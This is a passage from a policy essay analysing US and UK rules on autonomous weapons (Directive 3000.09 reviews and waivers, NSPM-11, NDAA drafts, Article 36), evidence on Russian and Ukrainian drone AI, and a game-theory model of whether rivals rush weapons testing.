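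Large programmes enter formal development at a procurement decision called Milestone B, and others enter it after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of what the Pentagon calls the programme. The army could fly the munition in an exercise without the second approval, but it would need that approval to send 50 of them to a war, even if it called them prototypes and the deployment an experiment.

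A working group prepares the reviews. Its members come from the offices for policy, procurement, research, law, testing and AI, and from the Joint Staff. A service can ask the group early whether a weapon will need approval. If the reviewers refuse approval, the service may not develop or field the weapon.

The munition needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the reviewers approved. Adding fuel trucks to its target list or moving it from open farmland to a city would probably require new reviews. Frequent small updates are harder to judge, because twelve monthly changes could each look minor and still add up to a different weapon. The directive's baseline is the version that officials approved, not the previous month's, so somebody has to track the total change.

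### How a waiver works

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The one-sentence waiver clause doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date or require the department to tell the public.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the duties to test the weapon, conduct a legal review and design for human judgment, because these also appear in parts of the directive that the waiver does not cover. A waiver also cannot suspend the law of war. If the army needed the loitering munition within weeks, it could skip the two meetings of senior officials but not the trials. In practice, the same urgency would create pressure to rush the trials, and the officials best placed to notice this would no longer be reviewing the results.

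Congress has taken an interest in these exceptions. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

### Why people think it is a ban

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise when choosing where, when and against what to launch. It has no general rule that somebody must watch or approve each attack. Descriptions of the directive often make it sound stricter than it is. Small Wars Journal (2026), for instance, describes it as requiring human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons, which readers could easily take to mean that somebody must supervise each attack.

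The munition that searches without supervision could therefore receive approval. Its sponsors would have to persuade the reviewers that the commander's choice of area, time and target type was enough. They would have a good chance if the weapon were meant for use against a known enemy tank unit in an empty desert, and a much worse one if it were meant for use on a road that farmers use. A refusal in the second case would apply only to that weapon and its intended use.

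A signature alone does not satisfy the directive. Reviewers must verify every item on their list, including the legal review, and exempt weapons must still meet the rest of the policy. The directive is best understood as a permit system that sets demanding requirements but few numerical thresholds.

### What the June 2026 memorandum ordered

President Trump's national security memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new edition every year. The White House wanted the update to keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's four "pillars":

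- Adoption: agencies must speed up their use of AI and remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial and open-source AI, and build their own when commercial products don't suit the mission.
- Assurance: they must ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously.
- Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties.

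The memorandum does not rank these pillars, so one official could cite adoption to remove a review and another could cite assurance to keep it. They would disagree about which reviews are "unnecessary". An army that has already tested the loitering munition might see its two reviews as unnecessary, while anyone who doubts the quality of that testing might still think they are needed.

The deadlines also create a practical problem. The Pentagon had to update its directive by 3 September, but the memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. An annual review would at least let the Pentagon add those methods later.

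The Department of Defense does not appear to have published an update by 8 December, three months after the deadline, though it could have revised the directive without releasing the new version. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but Congress did not require a public notice.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give troops the best AI while ensuring responsible use. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum did remove restrictions by rescinding President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which included a 2024 framework listing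 uses of AI that agencies could not pursue. But it left the weapons directive in force until the Pentagon replaces it, so the effect on the loitering munition depends on an update that the public has not seen.

### The Senate committee's rules

A week after the memorandum, senators were trying to limit the rewrite. According to Just Security, five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee then included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the language came from a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from another by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language.

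The draft would write the directive's existing review process into law. It would also give more content to "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that systems:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

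On a plain reading, these rules are stricter than the directive. The directive's 2023 edition lets reviewers approve a munition that searches on its own with no link to a crew, but it is hard to see how such a munition would "allow for supervision" or manual control after launch. A munition with live video and an abort button would comply until the enemy jammed its link. Lawmakers would need to clarify whether a weapon must only have these features or must keep them working throughout the attack. Requiring them to keep working would rule out many weapons designed mainly to work under jamming.

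The rule on records would help investigators after a mistaken attack. Engineers can store the image from a munition's sensor, the confidence score and the software version, but a neural network's "logic" consists of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons for its output. The record would also have to reach the crew before the munition destroys itself.

The committee also proposed a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its value comes from combining reports from different units. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 flights and 20 units each fly the munition 200 times. Each unit has about an 18 percent chance of seeing the fault, and one that sees it might blame bad luck. The fault would occur about four times across all 4,000 flights, and an analyst with all the reports might spot the common cause. This works only if units report near misses, which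 they may not do if reports lead to punishment.

The draft would write into law a ban on using autonomy and AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This limit became more important in June, when the memorandum rescinded the Biden framework that had barred agencies from removing people from decisions on nuclear use. Congress had already adopted a softer statement of policy on the subject in the fiscal 2025 defence act. The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, so software could still recommend targets to the people making the decision.

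The bill still supported the use of autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary says the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Small Wars Journal is only partly right that the Senate text would override the memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain". The text would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the reviews by itself, but officials could still use those reviews to approve a weapon that selects its own targets. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, with Kelly voting against it despite supporting the AI provisions.

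### The sparer House version

The House of Representatives took a lighter approach than the Senate. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft had sections on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, deploying AI models rapidly, and updating the policy on autonomous systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the House bill in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* for not strengthening human oversight and control. The Arms Control Association called the House bill sparer than the Senate's, and thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress.

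On 17 July, House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs sought much stricter rules by introducing the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill aims to ensure that people, not machines, make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force. Many people think the directive already requires something close to this. The bill's effect on the searching munition would depend on whether launching it at an area counts as the final decision. If a person must decide on each target, the munition would become unlawful unless the crew approved every dive.

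The two chambers seemed to agree most on incident reporting, since both had drafts that provided for it. They disagreed most on human supervision and control. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, five days after Beyer and the others introduced theirs.

### The negotiated bill of 8 December

Leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on the committee's bill and the bill the House had passed. The text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

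The section headings in its first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, include several that matter for autonomous weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on:

- standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones
- operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels
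- a repository for test and evaluation, with regional test hubs
- an alternative test and evaluation pathway for certain programmes
- deputy directors for the operational test office, and the availability of its annual reports

The section on the alternative test pathway has the same heading as one in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), so at least that testing proposal survived in some form. The test repository is different from the Senate's incident repository, which would collect failures and near misses.

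The Senate committee's rules on human judgment, fail-safes, target records, incidents and nuclear launch are not among the headings of the first two titles. They would more naturally belong in a later part of the bill, such as the title on cyber matters, where the House subcommittee put its AI sections. Neither these headings nor the June vote shows whether negotiators kept the rules.

The provision's exact wording matters as much as whether it survives into the final act. If the act only repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment", the loitering munition would face much the same test as before, although the Pentagon could no longer abolish that test without Congress. If the act keeps the rules on supervision and manual control, engineers may have to redesign the munition. If it only orders the Pentagon to update its policy, the Pentagon could still decide most of the policy's content.

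### How the UK's rules differ

The UK's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles to all defence AI, from targeting tools to office software. Defence organisations must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and more senior people must decide on the more serious risks.

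JSP 936 has the advantage of covering more than Directive 3000.09. It covers software that recommends tanks as targets to a commander, which the directive excludes unless the software is part of a weapon system. The American directive is more specific about autonomous weapons. It names the officials who must approve them and lists what those officials must verify at each of two reviews. JSP 936 has no equivalent two-stage review for autonomous weapons alone. A British loitering munition would go through the risk process for AI and the ministry's ordinary rules for safety, procurement and law.

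The United Kingdom and the United States set similarly flexible standards for human involvement. Since 2022, UK policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American standard, this may let a commander approve attacks within an area instead of on each tank, and it leaves officials to decide which contexts are suitable.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

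The UK and Australia also have a treaty duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation to follow Article 36. It conducts legal reviews under its own policy, including the two that Directive 3000.09 requires.

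A reviewer normally checks first whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, then whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and then whether it is indiscriminate by nature because users can't direct it at a military target or limit its effects. The first two questions are fairly easy to answer for the loitering munition because it has an ordinary explosive warhead, but the third depends on its software.

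Suppose trials over farmland support a claim that the munition makes fewer than 2 wrong attacks in 100 there. The law sets no error rate that decides whether a weapon is lawful, so the reviewing lawyer has to judge whether that rate is acceptable with the planned targets and safeguards. The lawyer can't judge this properly if told only that the munition is "highly accurate". Any approval can be limited to farmland without snow.

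A favourable review does not make every later attack lawful, because commanders still have to judge whether each one is proportionate. The review concentrates on a weapon's normal or expected use, so it may not consider the effects if troops use it in a city against instructions.

Software updates make it harder to know when a weapon counts as new and needs a legal review. Correcting a typing error probably doesn't call for one, but retraining a munition's target-recognition model could change which objects it attacks. A sensible rule would require a new review whenever an update invalidates the test results on which the previous review relied. States may also disagree over whether decision-support software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare".

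Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, each state reviews its own weapons. No international body checks these reviews, and states need not publish the results. Only a minority of the protocol's roughly 170 parties are publicly known to have a formal review procedure. Two countries with the same legal duty may therefore examine the same munition with different levels of care.

### Do the rules bind in practice?

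Defenders of the American system can point out that it makes named officials responsible. If the loitering munition attacks a bus, investigators can find out who approved it, what tests they saw and which uses they allowed. The prospect of an inquiry may also stop weak proposals before they reach the reviewers. Because the directive sets questions instead of banning technologies, the Pentagon can apply it to weapons that its authors did not foresee.

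Critics reply that the department writes the rules, applies them and can waive them. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls for Congress to put "robust guardrails" in the defence bill. Criticism also comes from Michael Horowitz, who once directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, and Vinh Nguyen. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, they discuss the June memorandum's strengths and what Congress should do next.

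The directive binds people inside the Pentagon, so an army officer who fielded the searching munition without approval or a waiver would be breaking department policy. But the defense secretary can change that policy, and outsiders would probably struggle to enforce it in court. The June memorandum also expressly creates no enforceable rights. Auditors found that AI projects do not always follow existing guidelines, and officials have admitted this.

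A law would be harder to remove, but not necessarily stricter. If Congress used the word "appropriate" without defining it, officials could still interpret it loosely. Any law would also depend on testers who can find and report faults, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon proposed cutting the operational test office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

There is little public evidence on how the reviews work. The fiscal 2025 defence act requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to publish a regular count of approvals, refusals and waivers. Even a full count would be hard to interpret. If reviewers approved all ten weapons they saw, their scrutiny might be too light, or the services might have withdrawn the bad ones beforehand. The department could help outsiders judge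 the reviews by also publishing how many designs it changed because of a review and how long each decision took, without revealing a weapon's range, software or weaknesses.

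## Is AI needed to counter adversaries who use AI?

Reviews and trials take time, and people who want to shorten them often say that rivals are not waiting. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals are fielding military AI.
2. It gives them advantages that armed forces without AI can't match.
3. Those advantages matter in the wars a state is likely to fight.
4. Therefore the state must field AI too.

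Governments openly argue that they need AI to counter adversaries who use it. In NSPM-11, the White House wrote that competitors were deploying "sophisticated autonomous technologies" with little regard for human oversight. It wants the United States to keep "technical overmatch", a lead that opponents can't close. In the UK, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* argued that whoever gets new technology to its forces "the quickest will win", and made a shift towards AI and autonomy an "immediate priority". Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) describes the aim as using technology "to keep up with its adversaries".

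Companies and former officers have argued that militaries need AI to keep up with adversaries. Computer Weekly reported on a panel where Henry Gates of Helsing, the maker of the HX-2 drone, said the UK had to "move fast" to avoid falling behind "other nefarious actors". Rupert Jones, a retired British general, added that an opponent who decides faster can gain momentum even if the decisions are imperfect.

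The conclusion is vague, because "AI" could mean a program that sorts photographs or a drone that chooses whom to kill. The second premise also confuses matching a weapon with countering it. An army can stop tanks with mines, so it doesn't always need more tanks. For each advantage that AI gives an opponent, a defence ministry has to ask whether the best counter is AI, an autonomous weapon or something simpler.

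### What Russia has fielded

The first premise is true of Russia, but most of the AI it has fielded is limited. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) describes the Molniya, a foam and plywood attack drone that originally cost about $300. Its basic terminal guidance follows a moving shape that stands out from the background but can't tell a tank from a tractor. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with roughly 400 Lancet drones, which cost about $50,000 each. Because a person picks the target, the Molniya is a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definition.

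Russia's V2U loitering munition is a more ambitious design that reportedly chooses its own targets. This claim comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The best evidence for it is that Ukrainian experts found no modem or other external link in the wreckage of V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025. Earlier ones, intercepted that June and July, contained mobile-phone modems, which an operator could have used to control them.

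CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS interprets this as the group choosing its own targets, but drones recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator may have intervened. The V2U's use shows that Russia is willing to field such a weapon, but no hit rate appears to be public, so its use doesn't establish that it gives Russia an advantage.

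Claims about swarms need similar care. CSIS describes six or seven V2Us flying together, possibly recognising one another by markings on their wings, while Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes dozens coordinating. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that the company had fielded any, and Ukrainian soldiers interviewed by CSIS had not seen them. Frontliner also reports that in 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, a drone that uses machine vision to find and strike targets.

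One way to counter Russian AI is to cut off its supply of parts. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones, and US companies accounted for 57 percent of the processors. The Russian V2U drone, for example, runs on an Nvidia module. Export controls have not stopped the trade in these parts so far.

### What is known about China

The evidence about China mostly concerns spending and intentions. The main public source is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of War, 2025), published on 23 December 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it says that in 2024 China kept investing in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) notes the Chinese military's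 growing reliance on AI. The Pentagon report also says, in a passage quoted by Deseret News (2026), that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

None of this shows how well any Chinese system works. China displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, which proves that the hardware exists but reveals little about its software. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no wreckage or hit rates from combat to study. For now, China affects drone warfare most clearly as a supplier. Russia's V2U drone has Chinese motors and batteries, while China has banned sales of key drone parts to Ukraine.

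Planners can't wait for proof from a war over Taiwan, so it is reasonable for them to prepare for systems that China is probably building. But they should allow for the possibility that those systems will work badly. An investment figure is weak evidence that only a particular autonomous weapon could stop China's systems.

### How much of the drones' success comes from AI

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from Ukraine. The figures below are from Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, Euromaidan Press's *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), and Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army Research Centre study based on 38 interviews.

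| Date | Share attributed to drones | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | More than 80 percent of enemy targets destroyed | Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, in Kyiv Post |
| March 2026 | 96 percent of Russian troops killed or severely wounded | President Zelenskyy, in Euromaidan Press |
| Mid-2026 | About 80 percent of battlefield casualties, and 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment damaged or destroyed | Molloy |
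| July 2026 | Roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides | CSIS |
| September 2026 | Over 95 percent of battlefield strikes | Fedorov, by then out of office, in Thomas |

The rows count different things, and Ukrainian officials have an interest in high numbers, but the figures still leave little doubt that drones now do most of the killing. They don't show how much AI contributes, because they don't separate drones that a person steers all the way to the target from drones that steer themselves.

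CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones, or about 0.5 percent. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all of them remotely. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still found that AI had not revolutionized the battlefield. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that this had changed by July 2026 because terminal guidance had spread to drones that hunt Russian supply convoys.

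The three- or four-fold improvement credited to AI guidance comes from the same CSIS study. It put the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent without AI guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a crew needs about eight drones for each hit at a 12 percent success rate and fewer than one and a half at 75 percent.

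These figures are estimates from soldiers and manufacturers, not results from a controlled trial. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that most small-drone missions had a success rate of 10 to 15 percent, but that highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 percent. For those pilots, terminal guidance would multiply the success rate by about 1.4 to 2.7. A "hit" can also mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. The gain is still probably large, and it comes from semi-autonomous weapons.

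### Attacks too fast for people

The case for automatic defence depends on the speed of the threat. If a radar detects a threat 10 km away, a propeller drone flying at 180 km/h arrives in 200 seconds, a jet drone at 450 km/h in 80, and a missile at 3,000 km/h in 12. A crew has time to identify and shoot at one propeller drone, but it can do little about the missile unless its defensive weapon fires automatically.

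Automatic guns already defend ships against fast missiles. The US Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, does this without modern machine learning. The best counter to a fast missile is therefore an autonomous weapon that fires at objects, and it doesn't need machine learning.

Ukraine stops slower drones with a mix of weapons. It used drones to shoot down more than 32,000 Russian drones in 2025, according to Fedorov's figures in Kyiv Post. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was stopping just over half of Russia's faster jet drones by September 2026, and that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on more drones. AI that steers an interceptor in its last seconds would help against jet drones, and the crew can usually still choose which drone to attack.

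### More drones than operators

Each small attack drone needs a crew of three to six people, but this limits how many drones a force can fly less than it seems to, because a crew can fly one after another. In mid-2026 Euromaidan Press reported that Russia had launched about 301,000 small attack drones in a month and that Ukraine was launching 50 percent more, or about 450,000. If each Ukrainian crew launched ten a day, Ukraine would need about 1,500 crews, or 4,500 to 9,000 people, which a large army can supply.

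The shortage becomes serious when a force wants many drones in the air at once. Launching 1,000 together would take 3,000 to 6,000 people with current methods. Software that plans routes, keeps drones apart and assigns them to approved targets could cut that number sharply without choosing targets. AI also makes it easier to find crews because they need less training. CSIS reported in 2025 that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

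Launching drones in large numbers doesn't require AI. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, and the basic model flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that about 17 percent of the drones launched that December hit something, or 28 percent if decoys are left out. In some of the largest raids, the rate including decoys fell to 5 percent, so large numbers don't always overwhelm a defence. But if even 12 percent of 5,300 drones hit something, that would be more than 600 hits.

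A defender facing large numbers of cheap drones mainly needs cheap ways to stop them. Guns and interceptor drones can do that, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies both hang nets over supply roads. Spreading out troops and supplies also helps, because each drone that gets through destroys less. AI can improve the guns' aim, but it can't make up for a shortage of ammunition.

### Jammed control links

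Jamming is the strongest reason for putting AI on an attack drone, though there are other ways to counter it. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 250 metres in nine seconds, so software only has to hold it on target for that long.

Some ways to counter jamming need no AI. Molloy describes drones that hop between radio frequencies. Molloy also reports that crews mainly used two bands in 2023 but have since spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, which forces the enemy to buy far more jammers. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. According to StrategyPage's *Winning*, these made up 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones in April 2026. One Ukrainian kit, the VGI-9, also has a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until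 it has flown past the jammer.

Cable adds weight and takes up room that could hold explosives, so it suits short flights. AI guidance works better over longer distances. Axe describes Ukrainian drones that use it to attack convoys up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone.

The case for an autonomous weapon is strongest when the operator can't see the target before losing the link. If a drone takes 50 minutes to reach a road, a truck moving at 50 km/h could be more than 40 km from where a scout last saw it. The drone must then find a truck by itself, unless a satellite or relay drone keeps the crew in contact with it. Alternatively, the force could attack something that doesn't move, such as a bridge or fuel depot.

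A V2U drone without a modem has no control signal to jam, so a defending army that relies on jammers needs another way to stop it. The army would need guns, nets, interceptors, smoke or decoys rather than a V2U of its own. Most of these defences also work against drones with human pilots.

### Too much sensor data

AI has no good substitute when there is more information than people can examine. Molloy reports that drones provide 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. If 1,000 drones each send back ten hours of video a day, watching all of it takes 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. Software that flags the few minutes worth watching can save much of this work, and it doesn't need to fire weapons to do so.

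Sharing information may be as valuable as analysing it. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told senators that Ukraine's Delta system connects "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network, while American systems remain fragmented. Russia is building its own version of Delta, called Svod, and the UK plans to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" by 2027. Much of this work is ordinary engineering, such as getting different companies' products to exchange data.

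A force can use AI to speed up analysis and still have a person approve each attack. Suppose an attack takes an hour: 20 minutes to find a target, 15 to analyse the images, 2 to decide and 23 for the weapon to arrive. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the total falls to 46 minutes. Removing the human decision as well would save only two more minutes. Jones is right that speed matters, but a force should measure which steps are slow before choosing what to automate.

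An enemy with good sensors and analysis also has weaknesses that troops can exploit without AI. They can hide, disperse and build decoys, and every false target uses up some of the enemy's attention and ammunition.

### AI-assisted cyber attack

An attacker can use AI to find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. The main danger is that defenders have less time to fix the flaws. Suppose attacks used to come 30 days after a flaw became known, and a force takes 14 days to install a patch, which left 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the force is exposed for 13 days.

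Defenders probably need AI here too, to search their own code for flaws before an enemy does and to test fixes quickly. NSPM-11 orders defence and intelligence agencies to seek partnerships with AI companies that could include joint exercises in attacking AI systems. Older measures remain just as important. Isolated networks limit how far an intruder can get, and backups and manual procedures let a unit keep working after an attack. The UK's review called for "hardening" critical defence functions.

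A lethal autonomous weapon does nothing to stop a cyber attack. It also gives the attacker another target, because someone who gets into its software might disable it or change what it attacks. Cyber-defence agents need limits too. An agent that can disconnect any suspicious computer could shut down a hospital or an air-defence radar by mistake.

### Which wars are likely?

Whether the third premise holds depends on where a country expects to fight. British troops defending a NATO ally against Russia could face much the same drones and jammers as Ukraine does. In a war over Taiwan, long-range missiles, naval defences and the search for ships would matter more. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, too wide for most of the small quadcopters that dominate the front in Ukraine to cross.

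Molloy urges Australia to learn from Ukraine now, and adapts the lessons to Australia's geography. Some lessons transfer well, such as frequent software updates and links that resist jamming, but others may not. A hit rate from flat farmland is weak evidence of how well a weapon would find a ship among fishing boats, so Australia would need its own trials before relying on Ukrainian results to buy one.

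Some of the military advantage in these wars also comes from having no crew on board, rather than from AI. CSIS gives the example of an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026. The operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. A remotely piloted aircraft would have made that rescue unnecessary, even without AI.

### What the argument justifies

The argument that AI is needed to counter adversaries who use it holds for AI in general. A modern force without AI would struggle to examine its sensor data, and its drones would miss more often under jamming. The argument supports autonomous weapons only for defence against fast missiles, and perhaps for attacks on moving military vehicles far behind the front in areas with few civilians. It does not support a weapon that searches a town for people.

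A rival's lack of restraint is not an advantage that others have to match. CSIS describes Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that the West observes, but attacking civilians does not destroy an enemy's tanks. Russia's disregard for civilians also doesn't depend on AI. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian pilots who can see exactly what they are hitting strike civilians so often that people call it a "human safari". These attacks show that human control does not guarantee lawful conduct.

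A capable enemy does not justify a lower standard of reliability either. Suppose a manually flown drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, so that each hit costs about $3,300. An AI version costs $1,000 and hits 75 percent of the time, or about $1,300 a hit. If decoys cut the AI drone's hit rate to 30 percent, its cost per hit rises to that of the manual drone, and below 30 percent the manual drone is the better choice. Failures before the attack also reduce the AI drone's advantage. If only a quarter of the AI drones can launch, as Bloomberg reported of the HX-2 in front-line tests, and 75 percent of those hit, only about 19 percent of attempts succeed.

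A system that attacks friendly troops can be worse than no system at all. Urgency may justify accepting more uncertainty about whether a drone will hit its target, since a miss often means losing only the drone. Urgency is a much weaker reason to accept uncertainty about what else the drone might hit.

Gates also told the panel that AI could deter conventional wars, as nuclear weapons deter nuclear wars. The political theorist Elke Schwarz warned against relying on AI for this and called for more investment in diplomacy. Deterrence also requires an opponent to believe that the weapon works. A nuclear test is convincing evidence of this, but demonstrating targeting software may help the enemy learn to fool it.

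### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster fielding reasonably reply that some faults appear only in use. Skydio, an American drone company, built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The drone met those requirements, but it used fixed radio frequencies and struggled against Russian jammers in 2022. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and developed the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

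Russia stopped fitting the V2U with modems within about four months, which shows that it is learning too. If a force could remove a tenth of its remaining failures each month, a 20 percent failure rate would fall to less than 6 percent in a year. A rival that waited a year to start would still have all of that work ahead of it, and its troops might be killed or injured because of the delay. Caution can therefore harm people too, though they are harder to identify than the people a faulty drone kills.

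But this is an argument for learning sooner, and fielding an unproven weapon is only one way to learn. Skydio, for example, learned from another country's war, and CSIS itself proposes that US forces experiment in training and exercises, "in environments the United States controls".

A force at war can also test target-selection software without letting it decide what to attack. The software could run in the background while a person flies the drone, and engineers could compare its choices with the pilot's. Ukraine recorded 819,737 successful drone strikes on video in 2025, so it has plenty of footage of strikes. Ukraine would also need footage of misses and of people and vehicles that pilots decided not to attack, because software trained only on strikes would not learn when to hold fire.

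Silent testing can't show how an enemy will behave once the system's decisions take effect. Decoys designed to fool a pilot, for example, may differ from those designed to fool software. Militaries can therefore learn some things only by letting the system act, and it makes sense to start with tasks where mistakes do the least harm, such as intercepting drones over open water.

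## Does racing with rivals lower safety standards, and can states agree on limits?

A state that arms to protect itself can make its neighbours feel less safe, even if it does not intend to attack them. If they arm in response, the first state may end up no safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives an example from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered from a weapon that gave neither side much advantage.

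According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US defence officials have said that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If Russian and Chinese officials reason the same way, all three countries could build weapons that each would rather nobody had. Arming isn't always a mistake, though, since a stronger defence can deter an attack.

### Testing or rushing as a game

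A simple game shows how rivalry could affect testing. Two states are about to field similar drones. Each must either test its drone fully or rush it into service, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

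If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both states rush and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that untested drones often crash or attack friendly troops, so that a state that rushes alone gets 2 instead of 4. A now does better by testing if B tests, but still does better by rushing if B rushes. The game has two stable outcomes, both states testing or both rushing, because in either case neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

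Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will test with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from testing and 2 from rushing, so A should test if p is more than one-half. A false rumour that B is cutting its tests could be enough to make A cut its own. But if accidents also made the payoff less than 1 when both states rush, each would do better to test whatever its rival did.

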